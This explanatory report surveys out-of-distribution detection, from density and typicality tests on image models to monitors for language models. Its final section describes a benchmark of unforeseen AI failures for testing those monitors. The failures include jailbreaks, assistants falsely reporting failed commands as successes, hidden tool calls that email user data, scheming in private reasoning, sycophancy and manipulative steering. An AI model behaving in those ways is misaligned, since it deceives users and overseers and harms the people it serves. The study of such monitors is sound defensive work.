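# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed neural networks and what it can certify

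## What an out-of-distribution detector measures, and what a pass might mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of statistical methods for flagging when an input to a machine-learning model looks unlike a set of reference data. The model is usually a neural network, a program with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A neural network returns an output for any input of the right format, even an unfamiliar one, so engineers add a detector to let a person or a fallback system step in. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), although statisticians had worked on outliers for decades before that.

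An alarm at least gives the operator an input to inspect. Most inputs to a working system raise no alarm, and it is much less clear what the operator can conclude from that.

### Why networks meet unfamiliar inputs

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A distribution is a source of data together with how often it produces each kind of item. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. Ordinary changes break the assumption in deployment. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention scans from another hospital's machines, lane markings in another city and speakers with another accent. Models often fail on such inputs without warning. When Hendrycks and Gimpel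 fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the network gave its top-ranked digit a probability of 91% on average.

Researchers distinguish two ways in which inputs can depart from the training data. In a semantic shift, the input contains a new kind of object. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, for which every label it can assign is wrong. In a covariate shift, the kinds of object are the same but the conditions differ, as when a network trained to find runways in clear daylight is used in fog. The runway is still there, so there is a correct answer.

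The usefulness of an alarm depends on the type of shift. A classifier should abstain under a semantic shift, but under a covariate shift people mostly want the model to handle the change, and an alarm on every foggy image may take a working system out of service. Yang and colleagues therefore treat semantic shift as the main target of OOD detection, with exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want predictions only on images just like those in the training set.

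### From reference data to an alarm

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a very simple detector for a runway-finding network. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in every training image. They then fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and marked off its extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. The detector measures the same properties in each new image and raises an alarm if any value falls in those extremes.

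Nearly all detectors give each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $t$, and otherwise let the input pass. This report uses higher scores for more abnormal inputs. Engineers fit the detector to data from a source called the reference distribution. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Engineers usually set $t$ with in-distribution data that they kept out of the fitting.

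The same method works on text. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built MOOD, a benchmark for language model monitors. They fitted detectors to safe conversations, scored new ones, and set the threshold so that 1% of safe in-distribution conversations would score above it.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) formally defines the task as deciding whether an image comes from $P$, the distribution that supplied the training data, or from a different distribution $Q$. The detector's score, however, depends only on the measurable properties of the image that the designer picked, and these may not reveal which distribution it came from. A truck parked on the runway would hardly change the brightness, saturation, entropy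 or edges of an image, so the runway detector would probably let it pass.

### The scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The surprisal of the token $u_i$ that actually comes next is

$$-\log p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, a token of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of about 0.7 and a token of probability 1/1000 about 6.9. Surprisal is only a number, whereas philosophers use "surprise" for a mind's reaction to a mismatch with what it believed. Perplexity summarises a whole text of $N$ tokens by averaging the surprisals and undoing the logarithm:

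$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a few very unlikely ones may barely raise it in a long text. If 200 tokens each have a surprisal of 2, replacing one with a token of surprisal 12 raises perplexity only from about 7.4 to about 7.8. Feng and colleagues encountered this problem with conversations in which an assistant lies about a failed command, where only a few tokens are unusual.

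Continuous data such as images call for probability density, which is probability per unit of volume around a point. A density model fitted to reference images gives each new image a value $p(x)$, and $-\log p(x)$ can serve as the score. Density depends on the units of measurement. For example, probability spread evenly over one metre has a density of 1 per metre, or 0.001 per millimetre. Density can also mislead. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) observed that density models fitted to everyday photographs may assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to everyday photographs.

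Classifiers offer a cheaper score. The last layer of a classifier produces one number $z_k$ for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=k \mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. It is the highest probability the network assigns to any class, $\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$. A low value counts as abnormal, so the abnormality score is its negative.

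An ordinary classifier assigns probabilities only to labels. Given a picture of an aeroplane, a classifier of cats and dogs still has to divide a total probability of one between "cat" and "dog", and it never computes how probable the picture was. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, including tokens that a user or another program wrote. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text, so a language model can be used to calculate the surprisal of its own input.

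The last score looks inside the network, at its activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took the activations $f(x)$ of a late layer, computed their mean $\hat\mu_c$ over the training examples of each class $c$, and computed one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

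$$\min_c\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales distance according to how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A displacement of 5 then adds 25 to the score in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. If the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the score equals minus twice the log-density of the activations under the nearest class, plus a constant. The score is then also a density score, but for the network's internal summary of the input, so two very different images with the same activations get the same score. Feng and colleagues adapted the method to conversations by fitting a single Gaussian to the final-layer activations of safe ones.

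### Two errors, one name

The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but increases the miss rate.

Papers use "false positive rate" for two opposite errors, passing an OOD input and raising an alarm on an in-distribution one. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as positive, so their false positives are OOD images that pass. They set the threshold so that 95% of images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) passed, and found that the maximum softmax probability also let through 34.7% of cropped images from another collection, TinyImageNet. Their own method, ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters the image before scoring it, reduced that to 4.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD images as positive.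 They report a similar false positive rate of 34.9% for the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, but theirs is the share of in-distribution images that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones.

Papers use different conventions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows Liang and colleagues, while Feng and colleagues use the phrase for false alarms. When a paper reports "FPR@95" with a threshold that passes 95% of in-distribution inputs, the figure is the miss rate, or the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

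Engineers can estimate the false alarm rate from reference data alone, but a miss rate applies only to the OOD source tested. For example, the baseline detector that missed 34.7% of the cropped images missed 12.3% of Gaussian noise images and 40.8% of scaled-down TinyImageNet images.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their absolute values. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the AUROC was 0.90 even though the network's average confidence on noise was 91%, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

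The AUROC also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, which an operator needs to know. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 35%. Then 9,440 inputs pass, of which 35, or about 0.4%, are OOD, compared with 1% before detection. Nearly all the inputs that pass are in-distribution, mainly because nearly all inputs were in-distribution before detection.

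### In-distribution with respect to what?

The boundary of a reference distribution is unclear even for a small image classifier. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step clearly marks where the images became OOD. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution.

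Language models make this much worse. Their training text covers a large part of the web, and Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that the line between in-distribution and OOD becomes blurry. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data either. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a stand-in for how unfamiliar a statement is. It supports this choice with OLMo, a model with an open training corpus, by showing that OLMo's perplexities correlate strongly with how often short word sequences occur in that corpus. Perplexity is reasonable for ranking statements by unfamiliarity, but anyone who defines OOD by perplexity can no longer test whether perplexity detects it.

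The other option is to choose the reference data deliberately. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, then inserts typos, which should be almost absent from the training data. Feng and colleagues trained their monitors on conversations that exclude certain known failures, though they acknowledge that some of those failures may well appear in the models' earlier, broader training data. Shaheen and Mendelson define the distribution by the system's purpose, so requests within a specialised assistant's scope are in-distribution and all others are OOD.

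The choice of reference data can determine whether a detector flags a harmless input. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe, in-distribution conversations into Swahili and ran them through a monitor that combined a safety classifier with a Mahalanobis score. The monitor flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis score, it flagged 7.6%.

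### Four things a pass might show

When an input passes, an operator might take that to support any of four claims:

- Resemblance: the input is like the reference data in the respects that the score measures.
- Common source: the input came from the reference distribution.
- Expectation: the deployed model expected this input in this situation.
- Reliable output: the model's response to the input can be trusted.

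Suppose the software behind a to-do list assistant has crashed, and a stand-in program answers every command with a message that the task was added successfully. A user asks the assistant to add "buy groceries" on Friday, the assistant sends the command, and it receives that message. The message passes the detector because the reference data contain thousands of such exchanges.

The message resembles the reference messages because it matches them word for word. But it came from a different source, and no score that depends on the text alone could reveal this, because identical conversations get identical scores. How likely an input is to have come from one source rather than another depends partly on what the other source tends to produce, and a detector fitted only to reference data lacks that information.

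It is harder to judge whether the deployed model expected the success message. The model may well give the message a high probability, but this could reflect either a situational expectation that this command should succeed because it was valid, or a generic prior that favours success in almost any context because nearly every command in the data succeeds. If the user had asked for 31 February, a situational expectation would favour an error message, but the generic prior would still favour success, and a success message could still pass. The score may also come from a different model. Feng and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate language model that they had fine-tuned on safe conversations, so a low perplexity is evidence about that model's predictions and has no direct bearing on what the deployed assistant predicted.

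The claim of reliable output is also false if the assistant now tells the user that the groceries are on the list. But an assistant that reads the list back before replying would find the task missing and could report that correctly, even though the message came from the wrong source. With the real software running, the assistant might still tell the user "Thursday". That answer could be wrong even if the first three claims were all true.

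Guérin and colleagues' brightness test also shows that whether an image is OOD does not determine whether the classifier labels it correctly. At the first step of brightening, when the images were arguably already OOD, the classifier labelled about four in five correctly. It mislabelled about one in sixteen of the untouched test images, which are in-distribution by the usual convention. For text, *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns against treating low perplexity as a sign of factual accuracy, since a model can give high probability to a fluent but nonsensical answer.

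## The case for probability density and typicality

A score can support the claim of resemblance more directly than the other three claims, and probability density is the obvious way to measure resemblance. If a model of the reference data gives an image a high density, or a text a low surprisal, inputs of that kind were presumably common in the reference data. The strongest version of this view has changed since the 1990s, and now requires that an input's density be normal for the reference data, neither too low nor too high, and that several related quantities be normal too.

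### Bishop's threshold

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed an obstacle to using neural networks in industry, the difficulty of showing that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and tested a measure of novelty on an application that monitors oil flow in pipelines. The method fits a density model $p(x)$ to the training inputs and flags inputs whose density falls below a threshold. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that a density model fitted to four classes of data, with 16 numbers per input, detected inputs from a fifth class.

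One argument for the rule is that a network has little to go on where it saw few examples. Suppose a model estimates the output at $x$ by averaging the noisy training outputs in a small window of width $h$ around $x$. With $N$ training examples, about $N h\,p(x)$ of them fall in the window. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N h\,p(x)},$$

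so halving the density doubles the variance. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, found a similar relation for generalised linear regression models. The models' error bars shrink substantially near training points, and where the data are dense, the part of the variance that comes from uncertain weights can be roughly inversely proportional to density.

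Unlike most arguments for density scores, this one connects density to the reliability of the output. But it covers only errors caused by a shortage of data, and a classifier can also mislabel an ambiguous image of a very common kind.

The other argument comes from decision theory. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of inputs come from an unknown source with density $p_O$, and the rest from the reference distribution with density $p_I$. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input $x$ is OOD:

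$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid x)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}.$$

An engineer who has no idea what the OOD inputs look like might assume that they fall evenly over the whole input space, so that $p_O(x)$ is a constant $c$. The odds then depend on $x$ only through $p_I(x)$, and they rise as $p_I(x)$ falls. An input is more likely OOD than not exactly when

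$$p_I(x)<\frac{\alpha c}{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose an instrument's normal readings follow a standard Gaussian, and 1% of all readings come from faults and are spread uniformly between −50 and 50. Then $c$ is 0.01 and the threshold is about 0.0001, so the detector should flag any reading more than about 4.1 from zero.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit this reasoning to Bishop and extend it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects more OOD inputs at a given false alarm rate than the ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$. If $p_O$ is constant, this ratio rises as $p_I(x)$ falls, so ranking inputs by low density achieves the highest possible AUROC.

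Everything here depends on the even spread of OOD inputs, and a spread that is even on one scale is uneven on another. Lengths that fall evenly between 1 and 100 metres do not fall evenly on a logarithmic scale. Järve and colleagues point out that a simple change of scale can also reverse which of two points has the higher density. They conjecture that there is always some transformation of the input space that makes the OOD inputs uniform, but an engineer would need to know something about the OOD source to find it. (Likelihood-ratio methods instead replace the constant $c$ with a background model.)

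### The failures of 2018

Deep generative models made Bishop's rule a practical option for whole images. These neural networks learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, and some also compute a density for any image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether that density could be used to detect images from another dataset.

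Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow $f$ converts an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$ through a series of reversible steps, and training pushes these lists towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Because the steps are reversible, the density of the image has an exact formula:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

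The first term is the log-density of the list $z$. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around $x$.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and then scored SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, which makes the gap about 3,300 bits per image. The model typically gave a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a photograph from its own reference distribution.

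The whole distribution of scores for house numbers had shifted towards higher density, so a few odd images did not cause this. The same happened when the researchers trained Glow on FashionMNIST (thumbnails of clothing) and scored MNIST (handwritten digits). Clothing averaged 2.958 bits and digits 1.833. Models trained on celebrity faces, or on the large photograph collection ImageNet, also gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of images they were trained on. But a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 the lower density, as Bishop's rule requires.

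The researchers found the same pattern in a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher density throughout training. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

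As the flat images suggest, low variance may explain the higher density of house-number images. Their pixel values have roughly the same averages as those of CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so the images sit closer to the centre of the distribution. In one colour channel, the variance was 49.6 for house numbers and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. For a restricted version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the gap in average log-density, which gives house numbers the higher average for essentially any parameter settings. They also confirmed that reducing an image's variance by moving its pixels towards mid-grey raised its density. Researchers still disagree over whether such failures come from bad estimates or from density itself.

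Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same problem and measured it as a detection task. Low density under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.075, which means that the house number received a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in more than nine out of ten random pairs. The same model reached 0.938 on shrunken ImageNet photographs and 1.00 on random noise. Density also did well outside images. A VAE trained only on ordinary credit card payments separated fraudulent payments from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained on examples of fraud.

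The density carries information about house numbers, since reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.075 to 0.925. But the reversed score would miss random noise completely. These results support a test that flags inputs with abnormally high or low density.

### Typicality

The idea that a density can be suspiciously high sounds odd until one looks at a distribution with many dimensions. Take the standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where each of the 1,000 coordinates independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance $r$ from the origin the log-density is

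$$\log p(x)=-\frac{1000}{2}\log 2\pi-\frac{r^2}{2},$$

which is highest at the origin. Yet $r^2$ is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie close to the radius $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$, and about 95% of them fall between 30.2 and 33.0. The origin has $e^{500}$ times the density of a typical sample, but no one drawing samples would ever get a point near it.

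The reason is that a thin shell's probability is its density times its volume, and the volume grows faster than the density falls until the two effects balance near radius 31.6. Going from radius 1 to radius 2, for example, cuts the density to about a fifth but multiplies the shell's volume by $2^{999}$.

The same thing happens with ordinary probabilities, so it also matters for the surprisal of text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, with a surprisal of about 511. A typical sequence has about 600 heads and a surprisal of about 673. Anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect that something had changed, but a detector that raises an alarm only at high surprisal would miss this sequence, because no other sequence has a lower surprisal.

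Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a detector on this observation. The typical set of a distribution is the region where the log-density is close to its average, and nearly all samples fall in it. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|,$$

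where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution. The researchers estimated $H$ from the training images, which worked better than using images that the model generated. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew random batches of the same size from held-out reference images, computed $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and took the 99th percentile.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Other sources were much harder to detect. With a model trained on ImageNet, the test flagged only 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation, but the test gives only one result for the whole batch. An operator who receives one strange image among thousands of ordinary ones has no batch of strange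 images to test. Morningstar and colleagues applied the test to single images and still got an AUROC of 0.870 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.064 for plain density.

Typicality therefore fixes the best-known failure, but it still reduces an input to one number. For example, the vector whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 has a squared distance from the origin of exactly 1,000, so its log-density under the standard Gaussian equals the average. Its $\hat\epsilon$ is zero, and it passes at any threshold. But it looks nothing like a sample, because the mean of a sample's 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.032, and this vector's mean is 1, more than 31 standard deviations above zero.

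Real images can produce the same coincidence. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on the clothing thumbnails and tested it on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. The densities of the two sets overlapped almost perfectly. The test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letter images, fewer than the 5% it flagged of same-sized batches of in-distribution clothing images. They saw a similar overlap with a Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. In both cases, no density threshold could have separated the two sources, whether it flagged high or low densities.

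### Asking several models

Any of these tests also depends on how well the model has learned the reference distribution. Choi and colleagues proposed to train several models from different random starting points and to distrust an input on which they disagree. Their score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which subtracts the variance of the log-density across models from its average:

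$$\text{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one model, and a low value counts as abnormal. Suppose five models give a familiar input log-densities of −100, −101, −99, −100 and −100. The average is −100, the variance 0.4 and the WAIC −100.4. If they give an unfamiliar input −80, −95, −90, −70 and −85, its average is higher, at −84, but the variance is 74 and the WAIC −158. The disagreement outweighs the high density.

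With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.075 to 1.00. This puzzled Choi and colleagues, because their experiment with Gaussians had shown that WAIC, like density, is highest at the origin, so it should not detect an input that is too close to the centre. They suggested that house numbers differ so much from CIFAR-10 that their density depends heavily on random differences between training runs.

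Others could not reproduce the perfect score. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed WAIC with five Glows of their own, the scores of house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10. They tried to match the original optimiser and stopping point more closely, but neither change made a difference. Morningstar and colleagues, also with five models, got an AUROC of 0.143. The perfect score appears to be specific to one set of trained networks, though disagreement between models may well be useful evidence.

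Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, used a test that an input passes only if it is typical under every model in an ensemble. They tried it on a known artificial distribution, a mixture of 20 separate Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, and fitted five models of the same form. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 clusters to cover the data, so it also put probability in the empty space between the true clusters.

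As a result, a single model's typical set was far too large. It contained about 95% of true samples, as it should, but only about 40% of the samples that a fitted model generated were typical of the true distribution. But the models put their surplus probability in different places. When Laine and Tomlin generated 5,000 samples from the five models and kept those that were typical under all five, 94.8% of the remaining samples were typical of the true distribution. The combined test still accepted 96.6% of true samples, so it removed most of the error without adding false alarms. The experiment is a clean demonstration because the true distribution was known, but it provides little evidence about how varied the mistakes of image models are.

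### Testing several statistics together

More models would not catch the vector of ones, since every accurate model of that Gaussian would give it the average density. A second measurement, such as the mean of the coordinates, would catch it. Morningstar and colleagues turned this into a general method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE). In statistical physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system have a given value of some property, such as energy. DoSE similarly estimates how common a given value of a statistic is among the reference examples.

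DoSE starts with a trained generative model and computes several statistics for every training example. For Glow, these are the log-density and the two terms that add up to it, the log-density of the list $z$ and the volume term. DoSE then fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each statistic. For a new input, it uses these curves to estimate how common each value is, adds the logarithms of the estimates, and flags the input if the total is low. Adding logarithms treats the statistics as independent, so Morningstar and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the usual combinations of values. Neither version needs class labels or examples of OOD inputs. Dario and colleagues' runway detector works in much the same way.

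Splitting the log-density into its two terms solved one of the cases where the typicality test had failed. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the test achieved an AUROC of only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 images, because their total log-density was typical of the faces. The same images were clearly distinct from the faces when the two terms were plotted separately.

Morningstar and colleagues compared the methods on the same trained models, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 were:

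| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Shrunken ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.064 | 0.794 | 0.520 | 1.000 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.532 | 1.000 |
| Typicality, single images | 0.870 | 0.754 | 0.548 | 1.000 |
| DoSE, smooth curves | 0.973 | 0.914 | 0.569 | 1.000 |
| DoSE, support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.930 | 0.571 | 1.000 |

DoSE scores highest in every column where there is room to improve, and it had the best average rank across all the dataset pairs in the study. But with a model trained on house numbers, plain density detected CIFAR-10 slightly better than either version of DoSE. Typicality did worse than plain density on the ImageNet photographs.

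The CIFAR-100 column is the most troubling for anyone who wants to detect new kinds of object. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of different categories, so it is a semantic shift with little change in style. Every method performed close to chance. Adding statistics helps only if at least one of them differs between the reference data and the new inputs. In the Gaussian example, a vector that alternates between 1 and −1 has the right radius and the right mean, so it passes both tests. Checking the largest coordinate would expose it, because the largest of 1,000 Gaussian coordinates is usually above 3. A designer can keep adding such tests, but passing them all shows only that an input resembles the reference data in the quantities measured.

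### Density inside a classifier

Järve and colleagues tried a different way to make density respond to an image's content. They suspected that the failures of 2018 came from computing density on pixels, so they computed it on a classifier's activations instead. Their method extends the Mahalanobis score by replacing its Gaussians with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into data by gradually removing the noise. The model can also run in reverse, mapping an activation vector to a point in the noise distribution.

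They trained a diffusion model on the activations just before the final layer of ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained. One score was the log-density of the activations. Another, the prior likelihood, was the log-density of the point in the noise distribution to which the model maps the activations. They compared both with six leading detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates OOD datasets into near ones, which resemble the reference data, and far ones.

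On CIFAR-10, the two scores detected house numbers with AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.939, whereas pixel density under Glow had given less than 0.1. On CIFAR-100, where every pixel-based method in the comparison by Morningstar and colleagues had performed close to chance, they reached 0.865 and 0.885. The prior likelihood averaged 0.894 on the near datasets, where the best rival reached 0.906, and 0.925 on the far datasets, where the best rival reached 0.935. A simple Gaussian on the same activations reached only 0.692 and 0.754, so better density models also made better detectors here.

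The improvement has a drawback. Pixel density takes the whole image into account, whereas the activations of a classifier trained on labelled images keep mainly what helps to tell the labels apart. Choi and colleagues give the example of an imaginary classifier that solves its task using only the first pixel of each image. A detector that uses only the activations would then treat any image with a suitable first pixel as normal, whatever the rest of the image showed.

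The method also performed poorly on ImageNet-200, a harder reference set. The activation density reached an AUROC of 0.522 on near datasets and 0.638 on far ones, and the prior likelihood reached 0.591 and 0.711. The best competing methods reached 0.837 and 0.939, and the simple Gaussian also beat the diffusion model, with 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small, or trained too briefly, to capture 200 classes.

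That explanation is plausible, because another score from the same diffusion model did far better. This score compares how accurately the model predicts added noise when given each of the classifier's five most likely classes. It reached 0.809 and 0.857 on ImageNet-200, so the diffusion model had learned useful information that its density did not capture. Järve and colleagues conclude that density is more sensitive to overfitting and underfitting than this score is. Engineers can detect some overfitting without OOD data by checking whether held-out reference images get lower densities than training images, as happened with the model trained on CIFAR-100. But measuring the AUROC of 0.522 required the benchmark's OOD images.

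## The case for detectors as an extra alarm on language models

A detector can be useful even if passing it certifies nothing. An operator who already runs a safety classifier on a language model's conversations can add a detector and check whether the two together catch more failures than the classifier alone at the same false alarm rate. If they do, the detector is worth running.

A safety classifier is trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it estimates the probability that a new conversation is unsafe. Its training data can only include kinds of failure that developers have already thought of, so it may rate a new kind as safe. A detector needs only ordinary conversations for comparison. Feng and colleagues want to flag a conversation if the classifier rates it unsafe or the detector rates it unfamiliar. This will flag some harmless but unusual conversations, but developers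 can check those and add them to the reference data. They also think monitoring is often easier than repairing the model. After years of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules, the most promising defences are still monitors.

### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

Testing this argument requires failures that are absent from the monitor's training data. These are hard to find for existing safety classifiers because their developers trained them on vast collections of known failures and will probably add any newly published ones to the next round of training. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors for the MOOD benchmark on a narrow set of 85,164 labelled conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model rate how harmful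 each response was.

They then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure that they had left out:

- **Jailbreaks.** In one, the user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, with the question written in a simple letter-substitution code.
- **Missing tools.** The assistant pretends that a nonexistent tool exists, or says that a failed command succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls.** In one example, the assistant emails the user's stored data to someone while answering a question about prime numbers.
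- **Insecure code.** The assistant writes a program with a security hole and does not mention it.
- **Scheming.** The assistant's private reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being obvious about it.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling responses.** The assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful actions.

The last three failures pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, while the first four have unusual prompts too. To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each one in samples of the training data. For four of the seven, it found matches in fewer than 1.5% of conversations. It found jailbreaks in 2.9% of the classifier's training sample and 4.0% of a separate training set of general instructions, where it also found hidden tool calls in 3.6%. Controlling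 responses had the most matches, at 7.8% of the classifier's training sample. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes. But on its own, the classifier also caught controlling responses more often than any other failure, so they may be the least new of the seven.

### What the detectors added

The monitor adds the two scores together:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{classifier}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

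The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught at a 1% false alarm rate, so choosing it does not involve the unseen failures. A very unusual conversation can raise an alarm even if the classifier rates it as safe. There is only one threshold, so adding a detector does not add a second 1% of false alarms.

The table gives recall (the share of unsafe conversations that raised an alarm) for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. The false alarm rate on safe in-distribution conversations is 1% throughout.

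| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
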